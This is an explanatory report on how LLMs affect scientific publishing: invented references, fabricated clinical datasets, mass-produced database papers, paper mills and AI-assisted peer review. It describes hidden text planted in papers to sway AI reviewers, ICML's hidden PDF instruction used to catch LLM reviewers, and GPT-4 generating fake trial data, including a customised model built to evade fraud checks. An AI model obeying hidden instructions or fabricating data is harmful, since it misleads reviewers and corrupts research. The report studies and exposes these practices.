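These phrases prove that somebody pasted text without reading it, but not that a model wrote the rest of the paper. By late 2024 Alex Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, had collected 500 suspected cases of undeclared AI use, most of them identified by phrases like these. Publishers had corrected only a few. Retraction Watch keeps a similar list. Papers with such obvious signs are a tiny and unusually careless minority of those that LLMs have helped to write.

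The reviewers probably did not read the first line of the battery paper before accepting it. Authors sometimes rewrite an introduction after the reviews are in, and reviewers may not look at it again. Copyeditors and authors also missed these phrases when they checked the final proofs.

The most famous case involved an image in a review article about sperm stem cells, which *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published in February 2024. The image showed a rat whose genitals were larger than the rest of its body, with labels including "dissilced" and "testtomcels". The article disclosed that its figures were made with Midjourney, which is an image generator rather than a language model, and the journal published them despite the disclosure.

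According to Frontiers, one reviewer objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors didn't respond and the journal published the article anyway. Another reviewer told a reporter that he had considered only the science and that the images were the publisher's responsibility. Frontiers retracted the article three days after publishing it, once the image of the rat had spread across social media.

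### Checks and penalties

Reviewers missed most invented references for understandable reasons. A paper may cite 50 or more works, and a reviewer who looked up each one would have little time left for the research. A false reference also tends to have a familiar author and a believable title. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints later published in journals remained in the published version.

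Software can do the first check for invented references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost for one conference at about four cents per paper, not including the time people need to examine what the software flags. At ICLR 2026, the senior academics who oversee reviewers checked the flagged references, and the conference's chairs then checked them all again. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

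ACL rejected its 100 or more affected papers even though reviewers had approved them and some authors may already have made travel plans. The authors have to start the submission process again. EMNLP 2026 arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submission. According to GPTZero, a single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, and the conference may bar all of the paper's authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. arXiv has introduced a one-year suspension.

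Banning all of a paper's authors is harsh when one of them pasted in a single bad reference, particularly if the others didn't help compile the list, but it gives co-authors a reason to check the references. Conferences that impose such bans will need to distinguish invented references from real but poorly indexed works more reliably than automated tools can on their own.

Journals have responded less uniformly. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal screens references when a manuscript arrives and rejects papers with invented ones, even if it had been inclined to accept them. It may also contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread. The *Science* journals use automated checks too, and a spokesperson said they had found no invented references in their published papers. But when Topaz's team did its audit,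 publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

Even a perfect checker would establish only that a cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider real citations that don't support the claim more common than invented titles and much harder to detect, because someone has to read both papers.

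## Fabricated data and mass-produced studies

It is much harder to find out whether the patients in a clinical trial existed than to look up a suspicious reference. People often confuse three problems with the research behind a paper. Some authors make up their data, which an LLM can now generate for them. Others search real data from a public database for any correlation they can publish. Paper mills, businesses that produce low-quality or fake papers and sell authorship on them, may use either invented or real data. Checks for fabricated data will therefore miss trivial papers based on real data.

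### Trials that never took place

In November 2023 the Italian ophthalmologists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could invent the data for a clinical study. They asked it for data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant and told it which should have better results. It produced records of hundreds of imaginary patients that favored that operation, although a real trial had found the two about equally good. Taloni told Medical Device Network that the idea came from seeing other authors try to create entire manuscripts with generative AI.

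The data looked convincing at a glance but not on closer inspection. Nature's news team asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the records. Many patients' first names did not match their recorded sex, and too many patients had ages ending in 7 or 8. Measurements before and after surgery were unrelated, whereas in real patients the earlier measurement usually helps predict the later one. In the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Matthias Wjst argued that making a credible dataset was much harder than Nature's report had suggested.

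Wjst then joined Taloni, Coco and colleagues for a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They ran 304 statistical tests on 12 datasets that GPT-4o had generated for fictional eye studies, and 103 of the tests (33.9%) showed signs of fabrication. Names again failed to match patients' sex, first appointments fell on weekends, ages were wrong, and measurements that should have been related were not. The researchers also tested 12 datasets from a version of the model customised to avoid these faults. Only 14 of those 304 tests (4.6%) showed signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic.

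Eight of the 12 improved datasets still had suspicious features, so the results are more mixed than Scimex's press summary, *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, which concluded that such datasets are easy to create. Taloni and colleagues had also designed the customised model around the same tests they later used to evaluate it, so other tests might have caught more. But they created the data in November 2024, and today's models are probably better at fabricating data.

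These checks require individual patient records. An editor who receives only a table of averages cannot look for weekend appointments or repeated last digits. Real data can also fail a check, because some clinics open on Saturdays. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the authors questions, not proof of fraud.

Invented images create a similar difficulty. Frontiers says in its *Editorial policies and publication ethics* that it uses software to look for certain kinds of recycled or manipulated images, and asks authors for the originals if it has concerns. An image generator can make a new picture every time, so a search for copies would not find it. The Frontiers rat was obviously absurd, but a plausible microscope image of cells would be harder to recognize as fake.

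### One health survey and hundreds of similar papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines roughly 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. The latest round covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the results and use free software to extract and analyse them.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers using NHANES data that each linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Of the 316 papers published from 2021 on, 292 had main authors who worked in China, compared with two of the 25 earlier ones.

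LLMs cannot have started this rise, because the count tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Ready-made software for analysing the survey may have mattered more at first. Suchak and colleagues think AI has since made such papers faster to produce. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing and the papers' similarity, without observing anyone using AI.

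A typical paper in the group tests whether one predictor, such as a vitamin level, is associated with one condition, such as depression, after adjusting for a few factors like age, sex and smoking. Depression has many causes that affect one another, so a study of one factor can easily mislead. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, give the example of vitamin D. One careful analysis of NHANES found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and reliable access to enough food. Three simpler papers reported the link anyway and had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the careful analysis.

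### How single-factor papers produce false findings

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 100 factors unrelated to depression should therefore expect about five significant results. A team that tests all 100 knows this and can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence for each factor. If 100 teams test one factor each, none of them makes that correction, and the five or so that get a significant result write it up.

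Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers linking depression to different factors and corrected the results as if one team had produced them all. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies each by the number of tests, 28, and by a factor that allows for tests being related to one another (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, or about 3.93). It then divides by the p-value's rank. The result for muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, which gives

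0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15 = 0.059

and so it was no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived. Physical activity was the subject of two of the papers, and its link to depression survived in one but not in the other.

The number of findings that remain significant depends on the correction method. The simpler Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits the factor of 3.93 and would keep all 28 findings, because every published p-value was below 0.05. That result assumes researchers tested only the 28 factors they published, but they probably tested others and found nothing. If they tested about 110, the simpler correction also leaves 13 findings. Nobody knows how many factors they tested, as Suchak and colleagues acknowledge, so these corrections show that many of the findings are fragile but not exactly how many are false.

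Authors can also get a significant result by choosing which years to analyse. Ten consecutive surveys contain 55 unbroken periods, and a weak association may reach significance in some of them by chance. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on an index of inflammation calculated from blood counts. Only four used all the available years. Two of the others linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Authors can have good reasons to leave out years, for instance if the survey did not always measure something they needed, but they should explain those reasons.

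Suchak and colleagues do not claim that paper mills wrote these papers, and they note that many of the associations remain significant and interesting. They searched for specific words in titles, so they probably missed many similar papers.

### The same paper several times over

Some of these papers repeat one another. Maupin and colleagues looked at 3,465 NHANES papers from 2021 to July 2025 and found 411 that tested the same factor against the same condition as another paper in the group, with at most minor changes in the years, ages or sex studied. The number of repeats rose from three in 2021 to 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Six papers in one year tested the link between chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score, which rates diet and lifestyle. *Frontiers in Nutrition* alone published 29 repeats of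 pairings it had already covered.

Repeating a study is valuable when it uses new patients. Six analyses of the same survey provide little more evidence than one, but a doctor who sees six papers may mistake them for six independent pieces of evidence. Some authors may not have known about one another, since several submitted at almost the same time, but others submitted after earlier versions had appeared.

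Plagiarism software offers little protection because it compares wording. Maupin and colleagues had LLMs reword published NHANES papers into three new manuscripts, with small changes to the numbers, and ran them through iThenticate, a widely used checker. Between 14% and 26% of each manuscript's text matched existing sources, with no more than 5% matching any one source. Those scores would not normally alarm an editor. The test was small, but it shows why a journal cannot rely on text matching to find a study it has published before.

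### Drug side effects, death records and other databases

In the United States, doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Researchers look for side effects that are reported unusually often for one drug. If 4% of the reports about it mention a rash, against 1% for other drugs, the rash may deserve a proper study. The method has helped reveal dangers, including a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer. But nobody knows how many side effects go unreported, and news coverage can prompt more reports, so the method cannot measure a patient's risk.

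About 100 studies based on drug safety databases appeared in 2021 and 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). Such studies made up nearly 60% of what *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published in 2024. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital who has studied the papers, said many of them have no research question. One paper presented pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat it. Such false alarms can lead patients to stop taking a drug they need.

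Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for similar surges in papers on 36 health and biomedical databases. They forecast the number of papers on each database from its trend between 2014 and 2022. Nine databases had far more papers than forecast in 2025, and the titles of those papers had also become more alike.

| Database | Contents | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 | Country with the largest growth |
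|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | 17.4 | Pakistan |
| TriNetX | Hospital patient records | 8.0 | United States |
| FAERS | Suspected side effects of drugs | 5.6 | China |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 | China |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2 | China |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 | China |
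| NHANES | US health and nutrition survey | 2.4 | China |
| UK Biobank | Health and genetic data from British volunteers | 2.3 | China |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3 | China |

Together, the nine databases accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Papers mentioning genomics, the researchers' comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold. The excess of 11,577 is uncertain because each forecast rests on only nine yearly totals, and it may include sound papers, since some growth has good causes, such as UK Biobank's release of new data. Spick and colleagues also say that from the outside they cannot distinguish organised production by paper mills from many individuals using LLMs on their own.

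Papers using CDC WONDER, a US health database, show that the problem extends beyond one country and one kind of career pressure. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a January 2026 preprint by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, counted 88 such papers in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors rose from two to eight, and one paper listed 31, even though the analyses were simple and the data free. The researchers read 40 of the papers, chosen at random. All used the same statistical method and software and had nearly identical limitations sections, although their author lists were completely different. Many authors worked in Pakistan, often with a few co-authors in the United States or Britain. The researchers suspect that junior doctors want publications to help them get training posts, and that courses may teach them a template. Some of the papers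 may be genuine collaborations.

### Journals' rules for papers on public data

Frontiers acted early, and in July 2024 began to require independent validation for studies based on Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic differences between people to investigate causes of disease. In May 2025 it extended the requirement to all studies of health datasets. Authors must now confirm their result in other patients or in the laboratory. Retraction Watch reported in September 2025 that *Frontiers in Pharmacology* had rejected 739 FAERS manuscripts since July 2024 and had published nine since updating its guidelines.

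*Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* went further in July 2025 and stopped considering uninvited FAERS studies of this type. It had already been rejecting over 80% of them, but its publisher said even the initial checks had become hard to manage.

The *Journal of Global Health* requires disclosure instead. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires authors to list every paper based on a large public dataset that any of them has published in the past three years, along with all earlier studies of the same question in the same data. They must also explain what is original about the study, how they corrected for multiple tests and what a chatbot contributed. PLOS has set common standards for the research question and the age of the data.

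Validation is the most demanding of these rules and probably the most useful, because a correlation that arose by chance in one group of patients is unlikely to appear in another. It is also hardest on researchers without money for new data. Rudan and colleagues point out that free datasets let young scientists in poorer countries do research they could not otherwise afford. These scientists could easily comply with a disclosure rule, but disclosure only works if researchers answer honestly.

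A stricter rule at one journal may also lead authors to submit the same papers elsewhere. Maupin and colleagues suggest that restrictions at Frontiers and PLOS may partly explain the 2025 surge in CDC WONDER papers. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) therefore advise reviewers and readers, as well as publishers, on how to recognise formulaic papers.

Spick and colleagues recommend that databases approve each user and that users register their planned analysis in advance, which would stop them from choosing years or variables after seeing the results. Approval alone seems less promising. CHARLS and MIMIC already require it, and TriNetX is open only to institutions with a licence, yet all three are among the nine databases with surges. Spick and colleagues also raise the more radical idea of treating any simple correlation in a public dataset as already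 available online and therefore not worth a paper.

Restricting access to data would also have a drawback. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that shared data help others to expose fabricated research. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, agree but add that open data also provide the material for mass-produced papers. The two arguments mostly concern different data. Authors who collected their own measurements could share them for checking, while those who run a national survey could still ask users of its data to register their research plans.

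### Paper mills before and after ChatGPT

Organised fraud was a large business well before LLMs could write a paper. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, a pace that would increase it tenfold in five years. Over the same period, the number of retracted papers would nearly triple and the whole scientific literature would grow by about a quarter. Some of the apparent growth in suspected papers may come from people looking harder for fraud. The researchers say most experts think the vast majority of paper-mill products remain undetected.

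Their best evidence of mass production comes from images. They linked 2,213 papers that shared images and found that the papers in each cluster tended to come from the same publishers at around the same time, as one would expect if a paper mill made a batch of papers from one stock of images and placed them together. Only 2.3% of these papers appeared in 2022 or later, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. This doesn't mean that paper mills have stopped, because readers need time to spot copied images and newer fakes may not contain any.

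Paper mills also rely on people inside journals. At *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who had accepted unusually many problematic papers or whose own papers were often handled by such editors. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted papers. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted. This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on LLMs, so better detection of AI text would not stop it.

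Brokers connect authors with journals. One, the Academic Research and Development Association, advertised guaranteed publication. In January 2018 it listed 14 journals, and in March 2024 it listed 86. When an index of reputable journals dropped some of the listed journals, the company replaced those with others. One listed journal, which was supposed to cover HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

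LLMs probably make paper mills cheaper to run and harder to catch. A paper mill that uses NHANES does not need to copy images or invent numbers, and Spick and colleagues note that formulaic dataset papers seldom contain the tortured phrases that gave away older fakes. But Richardson and colleagues collected their data by early 2024 and did not measure AI use, so their growth rate shows that the business was already expanding but not how much LLMs have added.

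### How much AI-made data has been published

None of these studies estimates how many published papers contain data that an AI invented. Richardson and colleagues counted suspected fakes, whether or not AI was used to produce them. Spick and colleagues counted papers based on real databases, and Taloni and colleagues tested datasets that nobody had tried to publish. Estimates of AI-written text don't measure invented data either, because scientists may use an LLM to rewrite a paper about real patients or describe invented patients in their own words.

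A sound estimate of how common AI-fabricated data is would need the original records behind a random sample of papers, and tests with known error rates on both real and AI-made data. Even then, a failed test might show only that the numbers were false. People invented data long before LLMs existed, and a suspicious pattern in the last digits does not show whether a person or an LLM produced them.

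Retractions greatly undercount papers with AI-fabricated data. Somebody has to notice a problem first, and a well-made fake dataset may never attract attention. The journal then has to investigate and act, which often takes years or does not happen. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in Richardson and colleagues' image network, although shared images are far easier to prove than invented patients. A journal may also retract a paper for unreliable data without finding out whether an AI made them.

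Retractions are even less informative about mass-produced studies of real data. By September 2025, Retraction Watch knew of only two retracted FAERS papers. One was retracted for naming a co-author without his consent, and the other during a publisher's clean-up of suspected paper-mill activity. Khouri was not surprised by the low number, because journals can hardly retract a paper for fraud if its data are real and it is merely useless.

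## Peer reviewers: their workload and their own use of AI

Retraction rarely removes useless papers, so peer reviewers have to keep them out. Reviewers have more to read than ever, and many now use LLMs to get through it. The best evidence comes from computer science, whose conferences review full papers, publish their statistics and run experiments on their own reviewers.

### Submissions and the people who read them

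Submissions to the large AI conferences have grown very quickly. NeurIPS gives its count in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) covers the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 figure for ICLR. The last row is for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which describes its earlier submissions in *Explaining the New Policies*.

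| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | NeurIPS |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | Kim and colleagues |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | Thakkar and colleagues; ICLR |
| AAAI | About 15,000 (2025) | More than 30,000 (2026) | Biswas and colleagues |
| STOC | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | STOC; STOC |

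STOC received about 800 submissions in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 because two related conferences had just grown by 50% and 66%. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. The committee also estimates submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, three times the 2026 figure.

Organisers have met the demand for reviews mainly by recruiting more reviewers. AAAI's committee grew to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times its size a year earlier. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers in 2026, 70% more reviews than in 2025. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submit, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the process. Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Recruiting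 more widely tends to bring in people with less experience.

Good figures on how often people refuse to review are scarce. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to assess workshop proposals, and recruited 353. Judging workshop proposals is a different task from reviewing papers, so the refusal rate for papers could be higher or lower. Conferences have to decide by a fixed date, so overloaded reviewers there probably hurry their reviews more often than they submit them late. Hurried reviews were a problem before most reviewers had an LLM. Thakkar and colleagues report that authors at the 2023 ACL conference flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor, mainly for vague criticism.

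### How much of the growth comes from AI writing

Machine learning was growing fast long before LLMs could write a paper. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 490 submissions to ICLR in 2017 and 1,013 in 2018. Resubmissions also add to the totals, since a rejected or withdrawn paper is counted again when its authors send it to the next conference. About 73% of ICML's submissions in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn.

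A rough calculation suggests that papers written mostly by AI were a minor part of the growth in submissions up to late 2025. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, found that 9% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had more than 50% AI content. That is about 1,760 papers, in a year when submissions rose by 7,922. Even if none of them would have existed without an LLM, they would account for only 22% of the rise. AI may have contributed more than this, because a researcher can have a model write the code for an experiment and then describe the results unaided. Pangram's count also missed some AI-generated papers that ICLR had already removed.

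The jump in 2026 is harder to explain without AI. STOC's submissions had been steady for two years, and the number of theorists is unlikely to have doubled in a year. By then, AI models could prove new theorems. STOC's committee says AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The timing matches the rise that Contaldi found in arXiv submissions outside computer science.

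ICLR's organisers say that much of the recent growth across machine-learning conferences comes from papers with no author qualified to review. Such papers take up reviewers' time without supplying a reviewer. They made up about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026, which desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its committee. Not all of them are AI products, since a fast-growing field has many newcomers, and the organisers call many of these papers excellent.

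### How many reviews are AI-written

In 2024 Stanford researchers estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several computer science conferences. Those figures are now well out of date. The AI-detection company Pangram classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company also checked its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and reports that it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

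Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but ICLR's organisers also took the problem seriously. After complaints in November 2025, ICLR (2025) promised to act on poor AI-written reviews. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. ICLR did not punish reviewers solely because their reviews were flagged, since a reviewer may have read the paper closely, made notes and had an LLM turn them into sentences.

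The newest figures come from ICML 2026, which assigned each reviewer of its main track to one of two policies. One policy banned LLMs, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The other let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues measured LLM use under both policies in three ways. The Pangram row covers 1,000 reviews by people whom the organisers assigned to a policy at random.

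| Measure | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by a hidden test in the PDF | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The hidden test catches only careless reviewers who give the PDF to an LLM and copy its answer. The anonymous survey's 22.5% is probably too low, because answering was voluntary, about 7% of the conference's reviewers did so, and Kim and colleagues left out those already caught breaking the ban. Pangram's 51.8% may be too high as a measure of cheating, because it includes "mixed" verdicts, which are the least reliable kind, and some reviewers may have used a permitted grammar checker. But these reasons are unlikely to explain half of all reviews. Under the permissive policy, the survey figure is higher than Pangram's, as expected, because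 using an LLM to understand a paper leaves no trace in the review.

There is less data on other fields. Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed signs of AI use. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) examined reviews from 2022 to 2025 for ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*, and found that AI content was increasing. Its detector was trained on AI reviews from a single model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and labeled each review as either human or AI, so it probably missed many reviews that people wrote and a model polished.

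### What reviewers use AI for

Of the ICML reviewers who said they had used an LLM, 73.8% had it polish their own writing, 66.5% used it to understand the paper and 37.5% used it to review related work. Under the permissive policy, 24.2% had brainstormed criticisms or questions with an LLM, 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of a review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, all of which the policy forbade. The policy did not mention checking a paper's technical correctness, which 40.7% had done with an LLM.

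Reviewers who admitted to dubious uses of AI often blamed their workload or said they could not tell which uses were acceptable. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. For example, a reviewer who asks a model only for help understanding a proof may learn that a step doesn't follow, which is a criticism of the paper.

About three-quarters of the reviewers who used LLMs thought they had saved time, and about as many thought their reviews had improved. One in eight said using an LLM took them longer. Reviewers who didn't use one most often gave the rules as their reason, but more than a fifth distrusted the models' judgement, and a similar share wanted to reach their own conclusions.

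ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on using LLMs, and 47% of the area chairs who answered the survey had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked an LLM to combine the views of several reviewers. An author may therefore receive an LLM-generated summary of reviews that were also written with the help of LLMs.

### AI feedback for human reviewers

ICLR tried a more limited use of AI in 2025, with people still writing the reviews and a model commenting on them. Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system of five instances of the LLM Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it. The system suggested making vague criticisms more specific and rewording rude remarks, and it pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions. It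 did not propose new criticisms, and only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see its comments.

The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The feedback therefore seems to have prompted about one reviewer in six to make a change they would not otherwise have made. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and machine-learning researchers who compared them blind with the originals found them clearer and more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer in the feedback group.

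This is good evidence that a model can get some reviewers to explain themselves better, but it does not show that they found more errors or made better recommendations. The system could not correct a review that was specific and polite but wrong about the paper. Reviewers who submitted early revised more often, so the feedback may have influenced conscientious reviewers more than careless ones.

### What happened when ICML banned LLMs

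ICML also used its two policies to run an experiment. Authors could insist on a ban on AI in reviewing their paper, and did so for 29% of papers. The organisers randomly assigned 10% of the remaining 16,877 papers to the ban as well. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the other 90%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

Reviews of papers in the permissive group were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved the difference. Kim and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers with at least one randomly assigned reviewer under each policy. The scores were again almost identical, and this time so were the quality ratings.

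In the experiment, the ban had little effect on scores, but many reviewers ignored it, so the effect of LLMs on an individual reviewer's judgement is less certain. The comparison of 940 papers had a margin of error of about 0.07 points on the score. If the ban changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, as Pangram's figures suggest, LLM use could have shifted those reviewers' scores by half a point without the experiment detecting it. If it changed the behaviour of 69%, as the survey suggests, the experiment could have missed an effect of at most about a tenth of a point.

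### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went furthest in the autumn of 2025, when it gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two from people. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, but gave no score or recommendation. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

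Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses to a survey in which authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They were rated 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors of their own. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI system judged novelty and importance poorly.

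These ratings probably overstate how good the AI reviews were. Everyone knew which reviews the AI had written, and people chose whether to respond. Human reviewers also gave scores that could get a paper rejected, so disappointed authors had more reason to resent them. Consistent with this, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, so its influence on decisions was probably small.

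### Planted errors and unstable scores

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system more directly by having an LLM insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of the errors, while the same model with a single simple prompt found 43%. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance, which matches the complaint in the survey.

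LLMs both created the errors and judged whether a review had identified them, and errors invented by one model may be easier for another to find. The test also did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would have scored well. But human reviewers do not set a high standard. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

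AI reviewers look less dependable when they have to give a score. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten attempts. Scores drifted for the other 43.5%, which is the figure the title should have used. Ten identical scores is a strict standard, and a change of one point may not affect a decision. Human review is inconsistent too, as NeurIPS found when two committees judged the same papers.

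It is unclear whether AI inflates review scores. *The AI Review Lottery*, a 2024 study cited by Biswas and colleagues, concluded that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance, but ICML's experiment found no such effect from allowing reviewers to use AI. Reviews written entirely by a model may be more generous, as they were with the AI reviewer built by Lu and colleagues. It is also unclear whether AI reviewers favour AI text. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that AI reviewers reward confident wording, but the study compared only versions rewritten by an LLM, so it did not test AI text against human text. Some authors have tried to sway AI reviewers with hidden text in their papers.

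### Punishing reviewers who use AI

ICML enforced its ban by adding an instruction to each PDF, invisible to human readers, that told an LLM to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by accident. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own.

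These reviewers had little excuse, since none had asked for the permissive policy and all had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. The ban also protects authors who don't want their unpublished work given to an LLM. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors who insisted on the ban had to be willing to follow it in their own reviewing, which seems fair.

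But the penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong, and some papers needed new reviewers after their reviews were deleted. The organisers concede that the test is easy to get around, particularly once people know about it, and some reviewers in the ICML survey called it "already obsolete". The test also flagged 2.9% of the reviews under the permissive policy. Having an LLM write a whole review was against the rules under that policy too, but ICML took no action on those reviews.

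In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, xz-liu argues that conferences should remove people who repeatedly write bad reviews, whether or not they used a model. This is the right aim, since a lazy review does the same harm whoever wrote it. But it is much more work than searching reviews for a hidden phrase, which takes seconds. Someone has to read both the review and the paper to judge whether the criticism is fair, and ICML's main track produced 90,822 reviews.

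### Making reviewers show their own work

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors never see this material, but the chairs can compare it with the final review. Reviewers may have all their own papers rejected if their original assessment differs substantially from the final review, or if they had AI write the original assessment too.

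The rule focuses on what matters most, whether the judgement came from the reviewer, and it lets reviewers with weak English get help. It may also persuade some to skip the LLM and submit their own text, as ICLR says it hopes. But it relies on honesty. A reviewer willing to pass off a model's review as their own can also deny using AI, which would leave the chairs with only a detector's result as evidence.

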